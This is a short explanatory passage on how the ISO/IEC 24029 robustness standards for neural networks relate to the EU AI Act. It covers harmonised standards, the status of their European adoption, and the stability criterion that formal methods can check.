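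### The 24029 series and the AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately robust, but it does not require a mathematical proof. Companies can follow harmonised standards, and once the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have approved the first part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series as a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for the part that contains the stability criterion, *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, shows that its adoption as a European standard is in development. The latest step recorded there is a review that closed on 10 January 2023. Adoption alone would not make that part a harmonised standard under the Act.

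In a voluntary standard, ISO/IEC recommend a stability criterion for any decision-making task that a neural network performs, and accept formal methods for checking it. A developer therefore needs an argument that covers the whole domain only when claiming that a network meets the criterion.
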